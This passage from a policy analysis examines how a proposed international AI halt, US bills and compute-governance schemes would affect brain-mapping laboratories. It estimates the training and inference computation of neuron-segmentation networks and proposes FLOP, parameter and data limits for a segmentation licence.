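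The table's last column also simplifies the question of whether the post-training limit applies to later training of models pretrained during the halt, which is unclear. The limit's definition mentions models made before the agreement only as an example, so its wording could cover these models too, but the commentary describes the limit as meant for older models.

### Approved techniques and carve-outs

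Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a laboratory would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data. Data from a human sample such as H01 might include information about a patient, and the draft provides for access logs and protection against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and inspectors from either country could refuse.

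The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on the Coalition Technical Body's AI Technique Whitelist. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would treat newer ones as a sign of banned research. Both main designs for segmentation are old enough, since U-Nets date from 2015 and flood-filling networks from 2016. But a list written mainly by people who work on language models could leave out flood filling because nobody had proposed it. A laboratory planning an unusually large run should therefore ask for its methods to be added well before it applies.

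Article IV, paragraph 4, allows the technical body to authorise carve-outs, which are exceptions for activities it considers safe. The examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and a general category covers other activities that the Director-General deems safe. Neuroscience is not among the examples. H01 was removed during a patient's treatment, but the map made from it is basic research, and a fruit-fly map is even further from medicine. Most connectomics projects would have to rely on the general category, where either member of the Executive Council could veto the exception.

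A carve-out could give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval, or it could permit runs above 10^24 under supervision. It would therefore do nothing for a laboratory whose runs stay below 10^22 FLOP. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention the separate 10^23 limit on further training, so it is unclear whether a carve-out could raise that limit.

Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits in Article IV without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create a superintelligence. A laboratory accused of this could not defend itself just by pointing out that its model only labels voxels. It would need to have obtained authorisation before exceeding the limits.

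### Research restrictions

The thresholds govern training, while Article VIII governs research, whatever computation it uses. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, as a precedent for controlling dangerous knowledge. Article VIII instead allows research by default and restricts only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It describes application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities as "permitted and encouraged", with examples including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Another passage in the article adds scientific discovery, which describes connectomics well.

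The article lists four kinds of restricted research, and a brain-mapping laboratory could come close to some of them:

- **Better training methods for general-purpose AI.** Training a known segmenter on new tissue is clearly outside this category. A technique invented for segmentation that also made language models much cheaper to train could fall within it.
- **Distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities.** Several small laboratories could train a shared segmenter over the internet with existing software. A new method that made such sharing efficient for very large models would be another matter.
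- **Better fabrication of AI chips.** This is unlikely to concern a neuroscience laboratory.
- **Faster or more efficient AI chips.** Whole-brain volumes are so large that someone might want to design a special chip for segmenting them. That project could be restricted even though its purpose was harmless.

The Research Controls division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. States would have to prohibit banned research, as well as funding, teaching and publishing it. The division would also answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries are. Below 10^22 FLOP, a written answer from the division is the closest thing to a licence that the draft offers a segmentation laboratory, and a laboratory with a new design would be wise to get one before publishing. Google might face closer attention,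 because Article IX would allow auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues write that the agreement should leave room to restrict other approaches to AI if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence, including connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, which relies on hand-written rules). They also observe that modern AI systems need far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. Someone who understood how brains learn from so little data might find one.

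The notes do not explain what a restriction on connectomics would cover. The concern is probably the finished map, which someone might use to design a new kind of AI, rather than the segmenter, which has a few million parameters and only traces cells. Scher and colleagues expect other approaches to AI to need much less computation than deep learning, so the FLOP thresholds would not catch such a system. Supporters of whole brain emulation want connectomes partly because they could lead to a different kind of AI, and a halt's administrators might restrict them for the same reason.

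### Other ways to draft a halt

The simplest alternative is a limit on computation alone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose stopping all training runs above a set amount of computation, and note that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP. They prefer this limit to tests of dangerous capabilities because regulators can measure computation before training and because tests miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Developers of a segmenter below the limit would not have to show that it was narrow, while a segmenter above the limit would be treated like any other large model.

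Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to build the limit into hardware, with tamper-proof caps on FLOP, chips that need a licence to operate, and restrictions on how chips connect to one another. These measures would affect any laboratory that bought the chips, even if its training was well within the law. The limit would need regular revision as algorithms improved. The researchers suggest that an expert panel could revise it based on how little computation a model needs to match the previous best performance on broad tests.

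The main legislative proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It combines a pause on systems above a computation threshold with a permanent ban based on how general a system is. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the secretary's new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

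An ordinary segmenter takes far fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so the bill's pause would not apply to it. The bill is stricter than the MIRI draft on fine-tuning, however. The MIRI draft counts the computation in the new training run, so a laboratory could make small adjustments to a very large old model without asking anyone. The bill's pause would instead depend on how much computation was used to train the original model. For example, a laboratory might want to fine-tune a large commercial image model to help proofreaders find merge errors. If that model had taken 10^25 operations to train, even an hour of fine-tuning would be illegal during the pause.

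Whether the permanent ban would cover a system depends on how broad the system's abilities are. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as exceeding people "across most domains" and doesn't mention modification. Neither description would cover a segmenter such as the affinity network that beat the human score on SNEMI3D in 2017, because it exceeded people in only one task.

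Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) loosely summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning breadth. If a statute used that wording, someone could argue that it covered every tool that outperforms people at one job. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, computers have done so in specialised tasks for decades, and regulators would have to decide how broad an improvement must be before it counts. The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A regulator who shared MIRI's concern about connectomics might try to apply that clause to brain mapping, although this would be a stretch.

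The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Both versions went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders has said he intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January.

Sanders and other lawmakers also proposed a moratorium on data centres earlier in 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it would prohibit building new AI data centres. A segmentation laboratory could keep training models in existing facilities, but it might have to compete for computing time. The law's definition of an AI data centre would determine whether a university could still build its own cluster.

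Europe's rules show how a halt could distinguish models by what they produce. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models were written for the AI Act, which regulates such models but does not halt them. As a rough test, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that size may still fall outside the definition if it performs only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A segmenter labels voxels, so it would not count as general-purpose at any size. Neither would the model that repairs gaps between slabs, because it generates images from neighbouring images rather than from text. This test suits brain mapping better than the others, though a developer could get around it with a dangerous model that planned or wrote code in some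 form other than ordinary language.

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and a second limit on the speed at which a model runs. Below those limits, Aguirre would regulate models according to how autonomous, general and intelligent they are, with the strictest rules for models that are all three. A segmenter is highly capable at one task but neither general nor autonomous, so it would face light rules or none.

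### Exempting, licensing or refusing

One argument for exempting narrow science outright is that it has low risk and high value. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a threshold set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. Licensing would also take a small laboratory a lot of time compared with the training it covered, since a single brain volume may need four or five models. The weakness of an exemption is that someone has to decide which models are narrow. Without a size limit, a company could describe a large general model as a scientific tool, and an inspector would learn otherwise only after the training had finished. A size limit removes most of this problem. The MIRI draft goes further and exempts every run below 10^22 FLOP, narrow or not, so nobody has to decide whether a small segmenter is narrow.

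Licensing makes more sense for larger runs. It would give the authority a record of what each laboratory trained and a chance to change its conditions as methods improved. Scher and colleagues also want medium-sized runs monitored so the authority learns of any algorithmic progress made despite the bans. Licensing would cause delays, and under their draft a laboratory's application could get stuck in an unrelated dispute between Washington and Beijing. In the United States, licensing also faces political opposition. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Reconstruction companies could reduce the burden by holding one licence and training models for many laboratories.

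Opponents of any exception can argue that each one gives states another reason to suspect each other of cheating. Their stronger argument is that useful ideas spread between fields. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Ideas from brain mapping have spread too. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed the U-Net in 2015 to segment biomedical images, including electron-microscope images of neurons, and developers of image generators later adopted it.

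This is a good reason to be careful with new methods, but it hardly justifies stopping a laboratory from training a known network on new tissue. The U-Net spread because its designers published the design. A developer of general models would learn very little from another set of weights for tracing macaque axons. A halt could permit such training freely and review only new designs, roughly as Articles IV and VIII would together.

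Refusing to license segmenters would slow new brain maps, but it would not withdraw the fly maps that are already public. If the coalition came to fear that AI designed from brain maps could lead to superintelligence, it would have to restrict that design work directly.

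## Limiting size: computation for training and for running the models

The total computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

F = n × p × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, t is the running time in seconds, and u is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation is hard to know without measuring it, but it cannot exceed 1. An inspector can therefore set u to 1 and calculate an upper limit on the computation from the chip inventory and the running time, without having to understand the model.

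A laboratory might train on 32 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most laboratories use for neural networks), each with a peak of 10^13 FLOP per second, which was good for a data-centre chip in 2016. In a week (604,800 seconds), the 32 chips can perform at most about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the MIRI draft agreement's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If the laboratory used 32-bit numbers, which would presumably count double, the total would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

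The other way to estimate a run's computation is to count the operations in the network. This takes more work, but it shows how far the ceiling is above the actual amount.

### A flood-filling network on a supercomputer

*Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping* (Dong, Keçeli and colleagues, 2019) describes training a segmenter on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, with the aim of cutting the training time from days to hours. The training data came from a single hand-labelled cube of fruit-fly brain, 520 voxels on a side. Each node worked on its own examples, and after each step all the nodes averaged their corrections to the network.

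With 1,024 nodes, the network reached 95 percent accuracy in about four hours. Each node had one Intel processor with 64 cores. A core runs at 1.3 billion cycles per second and can perform 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, so a node peaks at about 5.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The ceiling for the run is therefore

1,024 × 5.3 × 10^12 × 14,400 ≈ 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

The network was small. It had 24 convolutional layers, each computing 32 values per voxel from the previous layer's 32, which gives about 660,000 weights. Its field of view was a cube 33 voxels on a side (35,937 voxels). At roughly 55,000 FLOP per voxel for each layer, one forward pass over that field takes 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP. The backward pass used in training needs roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so each training view takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in total.

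On 2,048 nodes, Dong and colleagues processed 1,008 views per second. At that speed, a four-hour run would cover 14.5 million views and use about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 3 percent of the ceiling. With the best settings, a single node processed 10 to 12 views per second, about 30 percent of its peak. Utilisation can vary tenfold on the same machine, so a laboratory that guesses its utilisation should expect an inspector to use the ceiling instead.

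Dong and colleagues also describe a longer run of 8,317 steps, in which each of 1,024 nodes processed eight examples per step. At one view per example, that makes 68 million views and about 10^19 FLOP, or 2 × 10^19 after conversion to 16-bit operations. The examples were cubes 49 voxels wide, large enough for the view to shift by one move in every direction, which allows 27 positions. If the model had processed all 27 for every example, the converted total would be about 5 × 10^20, still almost twenty times below the Monitored Threshold.

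Despite the small total, the Theta network was nearly as accurate as the original flood-filling network. It scored 0.107 on an error scale where zero is perfect, compared with 0.097 for the original, even though Dong and colleagues skipped several of the usual refinements.

They also found that models trained with large batches (many examples per step) reached a given accuracy sooner but learned less each time they processed an example. A laboratory close to a FLOP limit could therefore use smaller batches and train for longer. A limit on running time would instead favor larger batches.

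### Affinity networks and models for proofreading

A flood-filling network moves its field of view eight voxels at a time, so each step covers about 512 new voxels. Dividing 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP by 512 gives about 10^8 FLOP per segmented voxel. In *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared several affinity networks with a flood-filling network and found that even the most computationally intensive of them needed two orders of magnitude fewer FLOP, which suggests about 10^6 FLOP per voxel.

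They trained their zebra finch networks on 33 labelled blocks with a total volume of about 200 cubic micrometres, or 1.2 × 10^8 voxels. If training takes three times as much computation per voxel as inference, one pass over these blocks takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand passes, a generous allowance, would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

Models that help with proofreading take images or shapes as input instead of labelling every voxel. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,485 expert proofreading decisions, with over 4.5 million images of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They used this data to train one vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. A common size of vision transformer needs about 3.5 × 10^10 FLOP to process one image. If theirs was that size, a hundred training passes over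 all the images would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

PATHFINDER is Google's system for joining fragments by shape. To reach the threshold over a billion training examples, its shape classifier would have to use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP on each forward calculation, roughly a hundred times what the vision transformer uses on an image. A classifier trained on fewer than two thousand real axons is unlikely to come close, even with synthetic shapes added. The models that generate those shapes may be larger, and a laboratory that wanted to train one should submit an upper limit on the training computation, calculated from the number of chips and the hours it would use them.

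The table gives the totals after doubling them for 32-bit arithmetic. All of them are estimates, and the numbers of passes are assumptions.

| Training run | FLOP, in 16-bit equivalents | Factor below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling network, four hours on 1,024 nodes | up to 4 × 10^18 | 2,400 |
| Flood-filling network, 8,317 steps on 1,024 nodes | 2 × 10^19 | 500 |
| Affinity network, 10,000 passes over the zebra finch blocks | 7 × 10^18 | 1,400 |
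| Vision transformer, 100 passes over ConnectomeBench2 | 9 × 10^19 | 100 |
| Any model, 32 chips at full speed for a week | 4 × 10^20 | 25 |

### Repeated runs and searches

Developers train a network several times, trying different values for settings called hyperparameters, and keep the best. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so a laboratory would have to add up the computation of all the trials in such a search. Scher and colleagues do not define "large-scale".

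The search for good training settings can use more computation than the final run. Dong and colleagues tested every combination of node count and learning rate and compared accuracy after 10,000 steps. If they tried eight learning rates at each doubling from 1 to 1,024 nodes, with one view per node at each step, the search would have covered 164 million views, more than twice as many as the 8,317-step run. Sheridan and colleagues compared six kinds of affinity network on three main datasets, which took at least 18 training runs before anyone segmented a new volume.

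These totals are still below the threshold. Dong and colleagues' search would come to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP after conversion, and the 18 affinity networks to about 1.3 × 10^20. A much more wasteful project might train five models for one volume, with five attempts at each, and run 32 chips at full speed for a week on each attempt. It would reach the threshold, with a total of about 10^22 FLOP.

The draft seems to treat each model separately, so it would probably count the five attempts at each model as one run of 2 × 10^21 and would not add up all 25 attempts. A laboratory that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also describe one large search as several small ones. A licence for segmentation would close this gap by limiting the computation for the whole project, including failed runs.

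### Running the finished network

Inference uses far more computation than training in this field, because it covers the whole volume. At a resolution of 8 by 8 by 40 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains about 4 × 10^14 voxels. An affinity network would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to process them, and a flood-filling network about 4 × 10^22.

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large and would contain 2 × 10^17 voxels. The affinity network would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the flood-filling network 2 × 10^25.

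Sheridan and colleagues estimate that flood filling a mouse brain would occupy 1,000 GPUs for about 226 years. At a peak of 10^13 FLOP per second per GPU, that is at most 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about three and a half times the second number above. Much of the difference could come from utilisation, faster chips than assumed here, or voxel size, since the expected exabyte of raw images is 10^18 voxels at one byte each. Their estimate also leaves out the substantial computation that flood filling uses to join fragments.

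None of the draft's FLOP limits applies to inference. If another halt limited total computation instead of training computation, flood filling a single cubic millimetre would exceed 10^22 FLOP, and flood filling a mouse brain would use about 20 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban starts. The tamper-proof FLOP caps that Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build into chips would also have to distinguish training from inference, or they would stop laboratories from running segmenters they had trained lawfully.

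### The sixteen-chip rule

The draft limits inference indirectly, because it requires clusters above 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities, whatever they are running. An H100 peaks at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s to fit the training thresholds. Running at half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week but the Strict Threshold only after two years, so someone with unmonitored chips could hardly train a banned model. The chips would have cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower limit, but they expect that inspectors would struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

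Training a segmentation model takes far less computation than the limit allows. A single H100, using 16-bit numbers at half of peak speed, could perform the 2 × 10^19 FLOP of the longer Theta run in about eleven hours. Running the models on large volumes can take much more computation, and the next table shows how long it would take 16 H100s at the same speed. *Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks* (Lindsey, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the figure of 40 trillion voxels for the female fly brain. The human brain estimate relies on *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), which states that the existing samples of about a cubic millimetre are a millionth of the whole.

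| Volume | Voxels | Affinity network | Flood-filling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain | 4 × 10^13 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 1.6 × 10^14 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| Cubic millimetre of cortex | 4 × 10^14 | 14 hours | 8 weeks |
| Mouse brain | 2 × 10^17 | 9 months | 78 years |
| Human brain | 4 × 10^20 | 1,600 years | 160,000 years |

All four existing reference maps would have been feasible on unmonitored chips with either kind of network. A mouse brain would be feasible only with an affinity network, and the nine-month estimate is optimistic. At 5 percent of peak speed, which is closer to what Theta achieved, it would take almost eight years. Images with 4-nanometre pixels would take four times as long as 8-nanometre ones. A reconstruction also needs other networks, such as a synapse detector and a model that masks out blood vessels and cell bodies,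 and these must run over much of the same volume. Sheridan and colleagues found that without such a mask, accuracy fell substantially on larger volumes.

Sheridan and colleagues estimate that flood filling runs five times faster with one network for coarse images and another for fine ones. Sixteen chips would still take about 16 years to segment a mouse brain. To finish in one year, a laboratory would need about 250 H100s with this shortcut or 1,250 without it. With an affinity network, it would need 12 or 13. The rule would therefore favour affinity networks, even though it doesn't mention them.

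The switch might reduce accuracy somewhat. On the zebra finch volume, Sheridan and colleagues' best affinity network matched flood filling in total error, but merged more neurons and had an average error-free path about a fifth shorter. They caution that the ranking of the methods changed with the size of the test volume, so nobody can safely extrapolate from this comparison to a mouse brain.

A laboratory could cross the threshold for a covered cluster without buying a large one. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task over a network. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Three neuroscience groups that each owned one such server could have a covered cluster if they kept the servers in the same basement.

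It is also somewhat unclear whether the rule covers ordinary scientific computers. Scher and colleagues convert speeds between number formats by multiplying by the number of bits. By that measure, the 1,024 Theta nodes were equivalent to about 11 H100s, which is below the threshold. But Scher and colleagues also list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters.

Laboratories could try to get round the rule by splitting the work between sites, because segmentation divides easily. Sheridan and colleagues cut their volume into blocks and processed them in parallel on many machines. Ten laboratories, each with 15 chips, could segment a tenth of a mouse brain apiece. If they coordinated the work over a network, the draft would probably treat their 150 chips as one cluster. The draft is less clear about laboratories that post hard drives to one another instead. Such a group should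 ask the technical body first, even though it would not be training anything.

### Working in a monitored facility

Work that exceeded the threshold could continue. The draft lets owners keep their chips and use them remotely after moving them to a declared facility, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors could ask operators to declare each job and could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.

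Some of the other controls would suit segmentation badly. The technical body could restrict the speed of the connections between chips, or between the chips and the data centre's network, to tell permitted inference from banned training. Training a large language model needs fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. Chips that segment separate blocks of tissue exchange very little, but they have to read an enormous number of images, so a slow connection to the network could slow them down.

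Segmenting a mouse brain in nine months would mean reading 2 × 10^17 voxels at about 8 gigabytes, or 63 gigabits, per second. The draft counts separate machines as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. If the technical body also limited the link to storage to that speed, just reading the images would take two years. A facility that segments brains should therefore have strict limits on the connection speed between its chips and looser limits on the speed between the chips and storage.

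The draft also discourages operators from housing AI chips together with ordinary processors, although Scher and colleagues concede that this is not strictly necessary. Separating them would be inconvenient here, because Sheridan and colleagues ran the agglomeration step, which uses the network's output, on ordinary processors.

If the technical body could not confirm that a facility's chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, so a laboratory nine months into a run would want to save its results block by block.

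### Whether a small model is a narrow one

A size limit would not be enough on its own, because narrow and general models overlap too much in size. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute, took about twice as much. Neither can hold a conversation or write a computer program. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that can do both, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. A limit low enough to ban DeepSeek-V3 with any margin would also ban ESM3 and Evo 2.

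The overlap is more of a problem for licensing at the small end. In 2023 the non-profit group EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. A common approximation for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest model and 2 × 10^22 for the largest. By this estimate, the smallest took about six times as much computation as the longer Theta run, and less than the one-week ceiling for 32 chips. Any limit that leaves a brain-mapping laboratory some room would also let somebody train a small general language model.

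Such a model would not be very useful. The smallest Pythia models produce grammatical text and little else, and Scher and colleagues consider models trained with around 10^22 FLOP to have been innocuous so far. A size limit therefore restricts the harm a mislabelled model could do, while limits on data and outputs are needed to ensure that the model is a segmenter.

The protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. At the historical rate of a threefold gain each year, 10^21 FLOP would achieve five years from now what takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP today. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the same amount of computation with today's methods produces a considerably better model. A segmentation licence would therefore depend on the draft's research restrictions as much as any other exception would.

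### A proposed limit

Reasonable limits for a segmentation licence would be **10^21 FLOP for each finished model and 10^22 for a whole project**, both in 16-bit equivalents. The model limit is about fifty times the computation used in the longer Theta run and two and a half times the one-week ceiling for 32 chips. One H100 running at half of peak speed would reach it in 23 days. The project limit leaves room for five models with five wasteful attempts at each. Neither limit should include inference, which the sixteen-chip rule already covers.

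The limit for each model should also count the computation used to train any model it was made from. Otherwise a laboratory could take a large general model, fine-tune it briefly on brain images and declare only the computation used for fine-tuning. Catena's pretrained segmenters would fall well under the limit if their training was similar to the runs above, and their developers could publish a FLOP estimate with the weights.

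An inspector can count a finished model's parameters in seconds, but cannot tell from the model how much training it received. A second limit of 100 million parameters would therefore expose most attempts to start from a large undeclared model. Existing segmentation networks would fit within this limit: the Theta network had fewer than a million parameters, and the affinity network that beat the human score on SNEMI3D had 1.5 million. A vision transformer of the common size assumed above would also fit, with about 86 million.

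These limits would exclude some legitimate work:

- **Training on every voxel of a large volume.** Some developers would like to pretrain a network on unlabelled images before fine-tuning it on labelled ones. One pass of an affinity network over a cubic millimetre would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly over the limit for one model. Sampling half the volume would fit, but a whole mouse brain would exceed the limit about 600 times.
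- **Adapting large image models.** Biologists have adapted Meta's Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects in photographs, to microscope images. Meta trained it on 256 chips for 68 hours, which gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and its largest version has more than 600 million parameters. A laboratory could not build on that version under this licence, however little training it added.
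- **One large network for many species and microscopes.** Such a model might eventually remove the need to retrain for each new volume. It would need an individual application, with evidence from smaller versions that the extra size improved the segmentation.

The second exclusion will be the most unpopular, since adapting an existing model is cheap and convenient for small laboratories. But the exclusion is hard to avoid, because a model trained on a wide range of photographs is already not narrow. A laboratory could still run such a model without training it further, or apply for separate approval.

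Under the current MIRI draft, a laboratory would not need the proposed licence. The licence would matter under a stricter halt, or if the coalition cut its thresholds threefold each year to keep pace with better algorithms. With those yearly cuts, the Monitored Threshold would fall below the computation used in the longer Theta run in the sixth year, and a laboratory would need a licence even for an ordinary segmenter. The authority should therefore set the segmentation limit separately, so that cuts aimed at language models do not automatically apply to brain mapping.

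## Limiting data: what "only electron-microscopy images" includes

A licence needs to limit the training data as well as the model's size. The simplest rule would allow only electron-microscope images. An inspector could check it by opening the files, and a model trained on nothing else could not write or hold a conversation. But laboratories also use in training labels that people draw, shapes that other models generate, and the parameters of earlier models. A licensing officer has to decide whether to allow each of these, and the simple rule gives a wrong or unclear answer for several.

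### Raw images and unfamiliar tissue

Segmenters often fail on tissue that differs from their training images. *Robust neural circuit reconstruction from serial electron microscopy with convolutional recurrent networks* (2018) reports that a U-Net and a flood-filling network, both trained on five labelled volumes from various organisms and microscopes, did badly on a volume from outside that set. A flood-filling network trained on one part of that volume segmented another part well. The researchers concluded that a network needed fine-tuning on labels from each new tissue.

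More varied training images reduce the problem. For *CEM500K, a large-scale heterogeneous unlabeled cellular electron microscopy image dataset*, Conrad and Narayan (2021) collected images from 101 unrelated projects and cut them into 5.3 million small patches. They removed near-duplicates and uninformative patches, such as those showing mostly empty resin, which left half a million. They pretrained a network on these without labels by training it to match two altered copies of the same image, for example one cropped and one brightened.

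After pretraining, Conrad and Narayan trained the network on labelled images to outline organelles (structures inside the cell, such as mitochondria) and the clefts of synapses. They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect outline scores 1.

They also pretrained a network on a million images from a single volume of mouse brain. On tests with mouse brain tissue, both networks had an average IoU of 0.893. On the other tests, the network pretrained on mouse brain averaged 0.489 and the one pretrained on varied images averaged 0.536. A licence that limited a laboratory to one species would therefore make its models less accurate on other species. It would not make them safer, because a network trained to find mitochondria does only that, however many species it works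 on.

The same experiments suggest that a laboratory would lose little if the computation limit stopped it from pretraining on every voxel of a large volume. Pretraining on Conrad and Narayan's half a million selected patches gave scores 4.5 percent higher on average than pretraining on the full 5.3 million, so the variety of the patches seems to matter more than their number.

In *SegNeuron*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues applied a similar idea to neurons, which are harder to trace than organelles are to outline. Their collection, EMNeuron, has 22 billion voxels from 16 datasets, about 3 billion of them labelled by people. They kept three of the datasets for testing. They replaced random patches of the images with noise and trained a network to restore them, then trained it to predict affinities on the labelled part. The pretraining lowered the variation of information on the three test volumes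 by 5 to 9 percent. They report that the model did about as well as models trained for a particular dataset, or better. Fine-tuning it on new tissue improved it further, which is a reason for a licence to permit fine-tuning even when a good pretrained segmenter exists.

Zhang and colleagues call SegNeuron a generalist model, meaning that it works on many kinds of brain tissue. It has 40 million parameters, and one pass of the network takes 471 billion FLOP. If both stages of training ran for the full 400,000 steps, they would take roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 16-bit equivalents, well below the proposed limit of 10^21. A model for many species would therefore need an individual application only if it were much larger than SegNeuron.

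A model trained only on electron-microscope images can still exceed the proposed limit of 100 million parameters. *Unifying the Electron Microscopy Multiverse through a Large-scale Foundation Model* describes EM-DINO, which its developers pretrained on 5 million images of many species and tissues. *QuantEM*, a set of organelle models, offers a choice between the EM-DINO encoder, with 302 million parameters, and a smaller one with 86 million. QuantEM's developers recommend the larger encoder for three of the four organelles they cover. All its training images would satisfy the strictest data rule, so a laboratory that wanted to fine-tune it could argue for an exception.

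### Labels from people and from software

A segmenter needs labels as well as images, so even a strict rule has to allow image blocks coloured in by hand, points marking synapses, and neurons proofread by people. These labels add little to what a model could do outside brain mapping, because each one only identifies a structure in an image.

Software produces some of the labels too. Sheridan, Harris and Manor report in *Bootstrapping Dense 3D Segmentations from Sparse 2D Annotations* that ten minutes of painting on scattered two-dimensional images is enough to generate dense three-dimensional training labels, which they claim cuts the labelling work a thousandfold. A rule that allowed only hand-drawn labels would take this saving away from the small laboratories that need it most.

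A licence should exclude written text, such as the comments proofreaders may leave on a reconstruction or the clinical records that may come with human samples. A segmentation model can trace neurons without text, but a language model disguised as one would need it.

### Synthetic shapes: MoGen

MoGen generates synthetic shapes for PATHFINDER's classifier. Rieger and colleagues trained it on pieces of the same 1,795 proofread mouse axons that the classifier was trained on. Each shape is again a set of points on a neuron's surface.

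MoGen uses a method called flow matching, which turns a random cloud of points into a neuron-like shape. During training, the developers take a real shape x₁ and a random cloud x₀ and place each point part of the way along the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here t runs from 0 (random) to 1 (real). The model receives x_t and learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. To generate a new shape, the developers start with a random cloud and move its points along the predicted directions in 100 small steps. The network also receives the positions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours. An earlier version without this information produced shapes with stray points and detached pieces.

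Rieger and colleagues generated 126 million shapes and used them to replace 10 percent of the classifier's negative examples, which are false merges. They did not replace any positive examples. If MoGen generated a faulty shape and it was labeled as plausible, the classifier would learn to accept that fault. This problem does not arise with negative examples, because a slightly faulty version of a bad merge is still a bad merge. Positive and negative examples were equally common in training, so the synthetic shapes made up about 5 percent of the total, or 2.5 million examples.

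These shapes reduced PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4 percent, from 0.79 to 0.76 per millimetre of axon. According to Januszewski and Rieger, most of the improvement came from fewer merge errors. They estimate, based on a projection of the total labour, that the improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

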